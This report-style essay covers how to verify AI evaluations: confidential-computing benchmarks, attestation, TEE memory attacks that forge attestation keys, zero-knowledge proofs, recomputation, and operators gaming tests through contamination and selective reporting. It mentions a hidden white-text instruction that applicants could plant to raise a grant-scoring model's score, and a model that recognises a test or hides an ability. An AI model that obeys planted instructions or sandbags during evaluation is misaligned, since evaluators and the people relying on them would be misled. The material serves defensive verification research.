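In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a part of Mozilla, ran two models with and without protection on a machine rented from Google's cloud with one H100, an older Nvidia GPU. At a fixed rate of requests, protection made users wait 22 percent longer for the first token from the smaller model and 28 percent longer from the larger one. Wang and colleagues report that total output dropped by 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but they calculated these percentages from the lower, protected figure. Measured from the unprotected figure, the drops are about 15 and 17 percent. They recommend reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity as a first estimate.

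Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested the newer B300 and found that a typical calculation ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed, but a model answering many users at once produced 13 to 27 percent less output. Data passing between the protected virtual machine and the GPU must go through an encrypted staging area. Each transfer adds a fixed delay, however small the transfer is, and transfers that would normally overlap have to queue. Much current software is designed to send many small, overlapping transfers. Turning off one scheduling option recovered 57 percent of the lost output in one test.

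Asad and Grunseid found a similar pattern on B200 GPUs. Each command from the main processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. One common program issued about 185 commands per step of text generation, so protection added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. With suitable settings and modified software, protection reduced output by about 1 to 3 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent with standard software in unfavourable settings. Training a model on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent slower, because the GPUs have to encrypt the large amount of data they exchange.

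| Hardware | Loss of output when answering prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | about 15 to 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B300 | 13 to 27% in most heavy workloads | Yin and Wang |
| One to eight B200s | about 1 to 3% when tuned, 30 to 40% in unfavourable set-ups | Asad and Grunseid |

The most favourable figures deserve some caution. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work at Phala. Both companies have an interest in making protected computing look practical. Asad and Grunseid's best results also depend on changes that the usual software doesn't yet include, and Yin and Wang say that most of their main figures come from single runs. An evaluator who rents a machine and uses ordinary software should probably expect something closer to the H100 result, or worse.

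Even a 27 percent loss of output would raise the cost of a test by only about 37 percent, and a test can run overnight, when a delay before the first word matters little. Loading a model with 120 billion parameters into a protected B300 took Yin and Wang almost five minutes with the standard method and 8.4 seconds with their own. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time needed for attestation, but it would have to be very long to make cost a serious obstacle. Cost is no longer a good reason to refuse a test in protected hardware, and Google's double-blind test of a Gemini model in August 2026 showed that a large developer can run one with a commercial model.

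The most capable models need several GPUs. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that protected computing didn't support running a model across more than one. Yin and Wang have since run protected sessions on pairs of linked B300s, and Asad and Grunseid have run models across eight B200s. But Yin and Wang point out that a control program on the host decides which GPUs connect to each other, and attestation covers neither this program nor the routes it sets up. On such machines, a customer has to trust the host to connect the GPUs correctly.

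### An AI that assesses grant applications

Bicakci's paper applies attestation to a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. Applicants who knew the agency's scoring guide in detail could write for the model rather than propose better research. But a rejected applicant may reasonably ask whether the agency used the model and guide it had announced. Bicakci's design keeps the model and guide secret while allowing an appeal board to check that the agency used them. The design has no prototype or measurements yet.

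The applicant, who supplies the text the model reads, is now also an untrusted party. A dishonest applicant could hide an instruction to give the highest score in white text on a white page. The agency's software therefore strips out everything a human reader wouldn't see, keeps a report of anything suspicious, and records hashes of both the original file and the cleaned version.

The cleaned text goes into a trusted execution environment (TEE) that has loaded the model, the scoring guide and the standard prompt. The agency has already published a signed list of these components' hashes, so it can't later claim that it approved a different version. After the model has written its scores and reasons, the TEE signs a bundle containing them, the hashes, the attestation report and a time stamp. The bundle goes into a log where any later deletion can be detected. A panel of people reads the assessment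 and makes the decision.

Suppose an applicant, Maria, appeals. The board hashes the file she submitted and compares the hash with the one in the bundle. It repeats the cleaning, because that step runs outside the TEE, and checks that it gets the same text. It then checks the measurement against the published list and the signature against the scores. The signature would not match if an official had lowered her score from 82 to 61 after the model produced it. If someone had removed her budget page before the model read it, the hash of the cleaned text would not match.

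These checks wouldn't reveal that an official had run Maria's application five times and kept the lowest score, because each of the five bundles would be genuine. The agency would have to set the number of runs in advance and log every one, just as a developer should register every safety test. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved versions itself, and would prefer an independent body to hold it.

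### What a valid attestation leaves open

Every check could pass and Maria could still have a legitimate complaint. Bicakci stresses that attestation doesn't show that a model is accurate or unbiased, or that the scoring guide is good. If the model undervalues applications from small universities, the TEE will sign those low scores like any other output.

The hospital test has the same limitation. The TEE would produce a valid certificate for 0 dangerous answers in 300 even if the evaluator wrote mild prompts or graded badly, so someone still has to check whether the secret test measures what its name suggests. Attestation identifies the weights, but it can't show whether the model recognised the test or is hiding an ability.

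The certificate is also only as reliable as the company at the end of the chain. A chip maker could misuse its signing keys to make a false report look genuine, and so could anyone who obtained keys it had lost. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon supplies both the protected hardware and the data centre, so if Amazon had one of its own models tested there, a hospital would still have to trust Amazon.

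Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each party relying on the result can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because every machine holds a copy of the secret weights and prompts. If two kinds of chip each had an independent 5 percent chance of being broken, an attacker would have a 0.25 percent chance of being able to forge both attestations, but an almost 10 percent chance of being able to steal the weights or prompts from at least one machine.

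### Physical attacks

A server's memory sits on replaceable modules outside the processor, so encryption has to protect whatever the processor sends there. In 2025 several research groups showed that someone who can open the machine may be able to defeat this protection. They put a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its socket, where it can observe or redirect the traffic.

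Two such attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with an older type of memory. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, reports that the device cost less than 50 euros and that an attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. According to Intel's response, the WireTap researchers recorded encrypted data and built a kind of dictionary from it. This is possible because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can learn to recognise it.

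TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extended the method to DDR5, the newer memory type, and to the latest TEEs from Intel and AMD. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). That requirement would stop a visitor who slips into a data centre for an hour, but not a company that owns the server, because it already controls the operating system.

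The researchers could extract the secret keys that chips use to sign attestations. This is worse than reading one program's memory, because anyone with such a key can sign a report about a computation that never took place. According to a post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they forged an Intel report with meaningless measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys also let an attacker run AI workloads outside the protection of Nvidia's GPUs, although the TEE.fail attack targets the main processor.

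Suppose the developer of the hospital model hosts the test in its own data centre. With a stolen key, the developer could run a more cautious model on an ordinary server and sign a report that the committed model gave 0 dangerous answers in 300. If it attacked the machine during the test, it might also be able to read the evaluator's prompts. The test would then be neither sound nor confidential, but the certificate would still look valid to the board.

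Intel and AMD consider this kind of attack outside what their products are meant to withstand. The forum post adds that changes to the processor's built-in software can't repair Intel's memory encryption, and that AMD plans no firmware updates. SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix. This position makes sense for a customer who mainly fears hackers or other tenants of the same cloud, but it is less convincing for one who fears the host. SecurityWeek notes that cloud providers use these technologies to protect data even from malicious insiders.

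Using the newest GPUs doesn't avoid the problem. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 among those affected. The B200 and B300 machines in the 2026 speed tests both had Xeon 6 processors. Asad and Grunseid say they measured how the protection affects speed and did not examine whether it is secure.

The attacks also undercut assumptions in both of the designs above. Schnabl and colleagues, writing before TEE.fail, relied on memory encryption to keep out physical attackers and said their protocol would also work on Intel's and AMD's TEEs. Bicakci, writing six months after TEE.fail, still suggests that forging an attestation might be possible for a state but not for an ordinary adversary. However, the equipment costs under $1,000, so most companies could afford to do it.

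A relying party can still get good evidence from a TEE if it pays attention to who can touch the machine. If the operator hosts the test, the result depends considerably on the operator's honesty. If the evaluator hosts it, a dishonest evaluator could open the machine and copy the weights. A neutral data centre with locked racks and cameras is better, though both sides then have to trust its staff. The board should accept reports only from specific, guarded machines. Otherwise, a key stolen from any other genuine chip of the same type could sign a false report from anywhere in the world.

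Rival states may not find a data centre or chip maker that they both trust. For them, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes openly auditable devices in sealed cases. The devices would erase their keys if someone tried to open the case, but nobody has yet built one that could withstand a determined state.

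## Checking the result when the hardware is not trusted

The owner of a machine may be able to forge its attestations, so a relying party may not want to depend on the operator's chips. It can instead ask the operator for a mathematical proof of the result, have someone repeat part of the work on other machines, or require equipment that both sides have inspected.

### Proving a result mathematically

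A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model with a published hash gave certain answers, without revealing its weights. South and colleagues present their 2024 system as the first complete demonstration of this for arbitrary models. It works as follows:

1. The developer commits to the weights by publishing their hash.
2. A program translates the model into a circuit, which here means a long list of simple equations that all hold only if every step of the model's calculation is correct. The program also produces a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
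3. The developer runs the model on the test questions in the usual way and records the inputs and outputs.
4. For each input, the developer computes a proof that the weights with the published hash produce the recorded output.
5. Anyone with the verification key can check the proofs.

Roughly speaking, the proof system turns the whole calculation into a polynomial, an expression like 3x² + 5x + 1 but with millions of terms, and tests it at a point that the developer can't predict. This saves the person checking from going through the equations one by one. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if *d* is ten million and the point comes from a range of about 2²⁵⁰ numbers, a false calculation has less than a 1 in 2²²⁰ chance of passing. No sample of prompts could give a guarantee this strong, but it covers only the arithmetic.

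The developer then has to turn 300 proofs into evidence for one score. Publishing them all in a bundle with the answers takes the least computation. It also lets outsiders work out statistics that the developer didn't report, such as accuracy for different groups. South and colleagues mention face-recognition systems whose overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. But competitors could use the answers to train a copy of the model, and in the hospital test the bundle would contain any dangerous answers. To hide the answers, the developer has to compute a further proof that checks all the others and calculates the score, and someone has to audit the scoring code. If an AI model grades the answers, this further proof has to cover the grader's calculations too.

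The weights stay secret, but the circuit reveals the model's general architecture. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes newer proofs that also hide the architecture and reveal only the model's approximate scale. So far they work for convolutional networks, a type used mostly for images.

The main obstacle in 2024 was the computation needed to produce proofs. South and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds to prove one answer from a tiny network of the kind that reads handwritten digits. Proving one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte proving key. Checking the proof took under 3 seconds. If the hospital model were that small and answered each of the 300 prompts with 200 tokens, one machine would need more than five years to compute the proofs. Many machines could share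 the work, because the developer can generate all the text first and prove it later.

zkLLM, another system from 2024, used a proof designed for language models and ran it on a GPU. According to Cankaya, it proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds. One pass can cover a whole prompt and answer, because a language model given a finished text computes its prediction for every position at once. At that speed, one GPU could prove all 300 answers in about 67 hours. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, this comes to roughly $130.

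Cankaya's draft cites research from 2026 but still bases its estimates on zkLLM. Proving time in zkLLM grew roughly with the square root of the model's size, so a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long, or four weeks on one GPU for the 300 answers. This extrapolates well beyond the 13 billion parameters that zkLLM's developers measured. Cankaya also cites a survey suggesting that GPUs and specialised chips could speed up proofs by 10 to 100 times, but zkLLM's figures already include part of that gain because it uses a GPU.

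These proofs work with whole numbers, but AI chips use rounded decimals, so the developer converts its model and proves claims about a slightly different version. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the conversion raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.520 to 6.528. That increase is too small to matter for most claims, although the conversion could occasionally change an answer.

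The relying party also has to trust the software that builds the circuit. In the system South and colleagues used, they must also trust a file of public numbers that someone computed from secret ones, because anyone who kept the secret numbers could forge proofs. Usually, many people create the file together, so that it is safe as long as at least one of them deletes their share of the secret. Other kinds of proof don't need such a file, but Cankaya notes that they are larger.

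### Repeating a random sample of the work

Recomputation is much simpler. The operator logs every job's prompt, settings and answer, and commits to the entries by publishing their hashes. A verifier picks some entries at random, and someone reruns those jobs on other machines with the committed weights.

If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and the verifier rechecks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

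1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

The arithmetic is the same as for the 300 clean answers, so with 1 percent of entries false and 300 rechecked, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Cankaya gives similar figures for other sample sizes:

| Entries rechecked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
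| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of entries, so a log of a billion jobs needs no more checks than a log of a million. Sampling can therefore catch widespread cheating with few checks. If an operator secretly gave a tenth of its customers a cheaper model, 44 checks would have a 99 percent chance of exposing it.

Rechecking a sample is much worse at catching an important lie that affects only a few answers. Suppose the model gave three dangerous answers in the hospital test and the developer replaced them with refusals. A verifier who rechecks 100 of the 300 answers has only about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one of the three. For a test this small, the verifier should repeat the whole test, which costs about as much as running the original.

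The machine that repeats the work may be untrustworthy. Cankaya suggests giving it only the inputs of each job, while a much simpler device that the verifier trusts keeps the logged answer and compares it with the machine's result. A tampered-with machine then can't just return the logged answer, because it never receives that answer.

A harder problem is that this machine needs the operator's weights and perhaps the evaluator's prompts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the mutually trusted computers this requires as "a tall order". Two companies might agree to use an independent laboratory, but rival states probably wouldn't.

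The operator can avoid handing over its secrets by computing zero-knowledge proofs for the entries that the verifier picks. Cankaya gives the example of an operator with 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. If it set aside 100 GPUs, or 0.05 percent, for proofs, it could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a 13-billion-parameter model. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could conclude with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of that day's answers were false, which could still mean more than 4 million false answers.

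### Why honest machines disagree

Repeating a computation can give a different result even if everyone is honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

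A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the GPU is handling together. Changing the order can change the result, usually by a tiny amount. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

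A verifier who required identical answers would accuse honest operators, whose results can differ slightly from the verifier's own. Ignoring all small differences, however, would let dishonest operators hide information in them. Harack and colleagues imagine an operator smuggling data out of a monitored building in the last digits of its outputs, which look like noise.

Cankaya argues that operators can make their answers exactly reproducible without a slowdown. They would log the type of hardware, the exact weights, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests a chip processed together). Only the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment. A verifier with different hardware can then imitate the original chip's order of additions in software. Cankaya has done this for a model with 4 billion parameters, but describes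 the program as a proof of concept that still needs to be faster.

Other methods allow for some noise. TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, stores a fingerprint of the largest numbers in the model's final layer while the model writes its answer. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier repeats the calculation and accepts a fingerprint that is close enough to its own. In the developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

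Token-DiFR, also from 2025, works from the answer alone. A language model usually picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, an honest answer is almost completely predictable. The verifier runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and measures how far each token is from the one the copy would have picked. The developers tested whether this could expose a model secretly compressed to 4 bits. Given 300 tokens from the honest model and 300 from the compressed one, the method could tell which was which more than 99.9 percent of the time.

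These are the developers' own results. Even rare false alarms add up over many checks. If a check wrongly rejects 1 honest answer in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks of honest answers is about 26 percent. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.3 percent.

Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't show its cause, which could be fraud, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The parties should decide beforehand how to respond to a mismatch, such as with further checks and then fuller disclosure. Otherwise a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or a verifier could treat every malfunction as fraud and soon destroy the agreement. The parties can be stricter about a log entry that is missing or doesn't match its hash, because rounding can't explain either.

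### Checking how a model was trained

Recomputation can also support claims about training, such as a developer's claim that it never trained its model on the evaluator's prompts. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers keep a training transcript for this purpose. A model trains on one batch of data after another, and each batch changes its weights slightly. The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, and commits to the checkpoints, the training code and the order of the data. The verifier later picks a segment at random, loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the training with the listed data, and checks whether the resulting weights match the next checkpoint, allowing for rounding.

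Suppose the transcript has 1,000 segments and the developer secretly used the evaluator's prompts in ten of them. Repeating 300 segments would expose this about 97 percent of the time, but it would also mean repeating 30 percent of the training. If the model cost $50 million to train, the check would cost about $15 million.

Shorter segments reduce this cost. With 100,000 segments, checking 300 covers only 0.3 percent of the training and costs $150,000. But the developer then has to store 100,000 checkpoints. For a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the weights alone would fill 1.6 million gigabytes. A developer might also need to falsify only a few segments. If ten are false, 300 checks will find at least one only about 3 percent of the time.

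Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud described a check that needs less computation in the same year. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so a verifier can test each checkpoint on the data the developer says it used just before that point. This exposes a developer that lists data it never used. It is less useful for finding data the developer left off the list, because the verifier has to know what to look for. In the hospital case, the evaluator wrote the prompts, so it could test the checkpoints on them.

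Transcripts could in principle also show that nobody trained a model to do badly on tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes this as plausible with the right hardware, but very difficult to do without exposing the developer's private information.

### Warheads

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. A country that has agreed to dismantle a warhead wants to show that the warhead is real without revealing its design, but the radiation readings that inspectors could take would reveal it. One solution is an information barrier, a device that analyses the readings and shows the inspectors only whether the object passed. Both sides then have to trust the device. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

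In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to test whether an object is a genuine nuclear warhead without measuring its secret design. The test compares the object with a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine, such as one from a deployed missile. Neutrons pass through the object into detectors that need no electronics, because each neutron they register leaves a small bubble. The host country secretly puts bubbles in the detectors beforehand, so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same agreed total. For example, if a genuine warhead would add 300 bubbles to a certain detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host starts it with 700. Inspectors who find about 1,000 bubbles in every detector learn nothing about the design. A fake that adds 450 bubbles brings that detector to 1,150.

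The host might prepare the detectors to suit a fake, so it has to supply two matching sets. The inspectors decide at random which set to use on the accepted warhead and which on the object under test. If the host has prepared one set for the fake, the inspectors have a 1 in 2 chance of catching it in each round. The host's chance of getting through five rounds is 1 in 32.

The 2014 proposal was based on calculations rather than an experiment. Even a perfect version would show only that two objects are alike, so if the warhead accepted as genuine were a fake, a matching fake would also pass.

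### Equipment that both sides have inspected

A language model performs billions of calculations for every token, so testing one requires electronics. But Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Designers have responded by limiting what the chips can do unobserved or how many parts both sides have to trust.

Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides build and guard a data centre together, preferably in a neutral country. The operator's own data centre publishes hashes of its work as it runs. Later, the operator sends the underlying files, encrypted, to the shared centre. Software there checks them against the hashes and runs the other side's secret tests on them. Both sides learn the result, and the centre deletes the files. Nothing goes in or out unless both sides agree, and each might keep the right to wipe or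 destroy the computers if someone attacks the building.

Construction of the centre could plausibly begin right away, but Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Cutting the centre off from all networks would make it safer, but both sides would then need a way to monitor the monitoring equipment and a carefully chosen way to get even a pass or fail result out of the building. They suggest, among other options, a flag that people can see from far outside. If software couldn't settle a dispute, human assessors could read the secret files and then live apart from most of society for a time.

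*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting the inspected part next to the AI chip. A small processor with an open design would sit between the chip and the outside world, inside the sealed case described earlier. It would monitor all data entering or leaving the chip and sign statements about that data. Many such devices could combine their records, letting a developer show that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computing without revealing the exact amount. The AI chip could remain untrusted. In 2024 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that one version of the device would take less than two years to design and test, and that it could fit existing chips. The device's designers expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

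Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, thinks researchers should put much less effort into chips that rival states could both trust. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers. Devices on the network cables hash all the traffic between groups of AI chips and the outside world. A glass splitter sends identical copies of the hashes to both sides, so the operator can recompute them and check that the devices aren't sending anything else.

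When the verifier picks some hashes to check, the operator feeds the matching data into a sealed enclosure in its own building. The enclosure contains at least three sets of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. All of them repeat the work, and a result leaves the enclosure only if their outputs agree. Both sides have to inspect only simple optical parts, such as the splitters and one-way links.

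A dishonest verifier could still use its computer to leak secrets by deliberately making its results disagree. Each such disagreement conveys one bit, so the two sides need to agree on a maximum number of disagreements, which would have to be low because an encryption key can be as short as 128 bits. Cankaya believes that governments and companies would accept the system only if it cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Cankaya's paper is a working draft that invites corrections, and some of the system's components don't exist yet.

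| Method | Main cost | What it reveals | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 67 GPU-hours for 300 answers from a 13-billion-parameter model | Usually the architecture, and the answers unless the proof covers the scoring | The mathematics, the software and, in some systems, whoever created the keys |
| Recomputation | A tiny share of the work for a large log, all of it for a small test | Weights and prompts, to whoever repeats the work | The people and machines that repeat it |
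| Neutral data centre | A new building with permanent guards and inspections | Only the agreed result, if the security holds | The inspections, the guards and the chips inside |
| Sealed processor beside each AI chip | New hardware for every chip or group of chips | Only the agreed statements | The case, the open design and the supply chain |
| Cankaya's design | A target of under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware | Hashes, the agreed result and one bit per disagreement | Each side's own computers, the optical parts and the guards |

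The hospital board would hardly need the last three. If the developer and the evaluator can agree on an independent laboratory, regenerating all 300 answers there takes little computation and gives good evidence that the committed model produced the originals. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra computation if the developer won't give its weights to anyone.

### Work outside the log

Harack and colleagues note that verifiable computing can show that a computation took place, but not that no others did. Even if the developer proves every answer in the hospital test, and a laboratory repeats every calculation without finding an error, the developer could have run 20 tests and logged only the one that its model passed.

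Their own scheme is meant to cover everything inside a monitored perimeter. Inspectors check which machines are in the building, and devices at the boundary hash all the traffic. Cankaya would also occasionally fill the machines' memory with random data and test at short notice whether they still hold it, so that no room is left for a hidden model. But none of this would reveal a second data centre the operator never declared. To find one, Harack and colleagues would rely on intelligence work and outside evidence, such as a country's investments in computing and electricity.

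The perimeter also has a gap if the model uses the internet. Harack and colleagues say their scheme isn't enough by itself in that case, because outside tools can carry data in both directions. This matters for AI agents, which often look things up and run programs on other machines.

Like attestation, these methods can't improve the test itself. South and colleagues say that a result proven with their system is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the science of evaluation is so young that many important properties may remain impossible to verify, even when everyone knows that the test was run on the right model.

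## Keeping the operator from shaping the result

An operator can get a misleading result from a test that ran as agreed. Even if a laboratory confirms that the committed model produced all 300 answers in the hospital test, the developer may have trained the model on the prompts beforehand, run many tests and published the best one, or given the evaluator too little time to find a problem. Most evaluators have no such laboratory and reach the model only through an API, so the operator can recognise their requests and answer them differently from other users' requests.

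### Training on the questions

A model trained on a test's questions can do well on them without having the property they are meant to measure. Researchers call this contamination.

The simplest way to detect whether a model was trained on the test questions is to search its training data for them. The operator has to supply the data or run the search, and a search for matching words misses translated or reworded questions. Some public tests include a long random string in the file. A model that can complete the string from its first half was almost certainly trained on the file, but a dishonest operator can delete the string and keep the questions.

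If the evaluator can see the probabilities that the model assigns to text, it can also use the order of the questions to check whether the model was trained on the file. A model that wasn't trained on it should not favor the published order over a shuffled one, so the chance that it assigns the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100. An operator can defeat this check by shuffling the questions before training.

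Comparing published prompts with new ones is harder to evade. Suppose the model gives no dangerous answers to 300 published prompts but nine to 300 new ones. If the two sets were equally difficult and the model had seen neither, all nine would fall in the new set only about 0.2 percent of the time. But the new prompts might be harder, in which case a model that had seen neither set would show the same gap. To rule this out, the evaluator can write all 600 prompts at once, publish a random half and keep the rest secret.

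Private or freshly written questions prevent most contamination, but they take a long time to write. An expert who can write and check ten good questions a day needs six working weeks to produce 300. Once the evaluator sends them to the operator's servers, it should treat them as published.

An operator can learn a lot from such traffic even if no question repeats. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce an influential public ranking. A company that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt sent to that model, which could help it train for the site even though users can ask anything they like. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the prompts on the site. About 7 percent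 of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of the final training data came from the arena. They compared each version with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general exam |
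|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the win rate on arena-style prompts but did not improve general knowledge. LMArena, which operates the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts graded by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a company would gain on the live site. The objection is fair, but the hospital test is also a fixed set of prompts of one kind, so the experiment is uncomfortably close to that case.

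Replacing used prompts with new ones in the same style solves only part of the problem, because an operator that has seen 300 of an evaluator's prompts has a good idea of what the next 300 will look like. The evaluator can hire different people to write the prompts each time, or run the test in protected hardware so that the operator never sees them.

### Choosing what to report

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on the arena and published only the score of the version they chose to release. Their data covered about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To count the private versions, they used a program to collect about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity. They attributed 27 private versions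 to Meta, all from the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate ranking for image tasks. They found none from academic laboratories.

Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests. But LMArena's list of disputed claims doesn't include the count of 27.

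Publishing only the best score raises it even if every version is equally good. Each measured score is the true level plus a random error, whose typical size is the standard error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, any one of them is below two standard errors with probability 0.9772. All 27 are below it with probability

0.9772²⁷ ≈ 0.54.

The best of the 27 versions has a 46 percent chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level. On average it scores 2.0 standard errors too high, compared with 0.56 for the better of two versions and about 1.5 for the best of ten.

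Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. Four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. On the arena's scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of the votes, a small advantage but enough to pass several competitors.

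LMArena replied that the two margins of error overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a company that can discard its unlucky scores can use this noise to publish a higher score.

LMArena also disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated it, and their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the simulated models vary, which the researchers chose. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. This seems reasonable, because the standard error with 3,000 votes is about 6 points and the best of 50 scores averages 2.25 standard errors above the mean, or about 14 points. The gain shrinks as new users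 vote after the release, but if the old votes still count, 3,000 new ones only halve it.

LMArena also argued that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that a good benchmark is meant to find the best version. Versions do vary in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them is real. In an earlier reply, LMArena had stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. Simon Willison objected on his blog that this missed the point, because companies could still submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw the ones that scored poorly. The public also never sees the withdrawn scores, which would show how reliably a company builds good models.

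The effect is smaller if all the versions answer the same questions, because a lucky choice of questions then helps them all. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions can count as 5 to 19 independent tries in a test of whether the winner really beats a competitor. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the average excess of the best of 27 falls from 2.0 standard errors to 2.0 × √(1 − *r*). For one small family of models, Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the random sample and 0.92 when they treated whole exam subjects as the sample. Those correlations would reduce the excess to about 1.5 and 0.6 standard errors. On the arena, different users judge different versions, so the errors are probably closer to independent.

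Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a company tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tried before a published lead lost its statistical support. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed tests, a third-placed model's lead over the next model would lose that support if its maker had tried as few as three versions. But 391 of 394 such leads lacked support even if each maker had tried only one version, which means much of the ranking was noise even without selection.

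The remedy is to register every run before it starts and publish every result. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to forbid companies from withdrawing scores and to set a public limit on how many private versions a company can test, for example three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets a company test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before testing ends. Arena marks the score of such a model as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. Once testing begins on a model that is already public, nobody can stop it and Arena will publish the score. A safety test needs this stricter rule for unreleased models as well.

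An operator can get around registration by running private tests first and then registering only the version that did well. The registered test therefore has to use questions that played no part in the private tests, so that lucky results on those tests don't affect the registered score. Operators can also hire several evaluators and publish only the most favorable report. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would prevent this.

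### Answering the auditor differently

Volkswagen's emissions software detected when a car was being tested, so a better laboratory would not have caught it. Researchers exposed it by fitting portable instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

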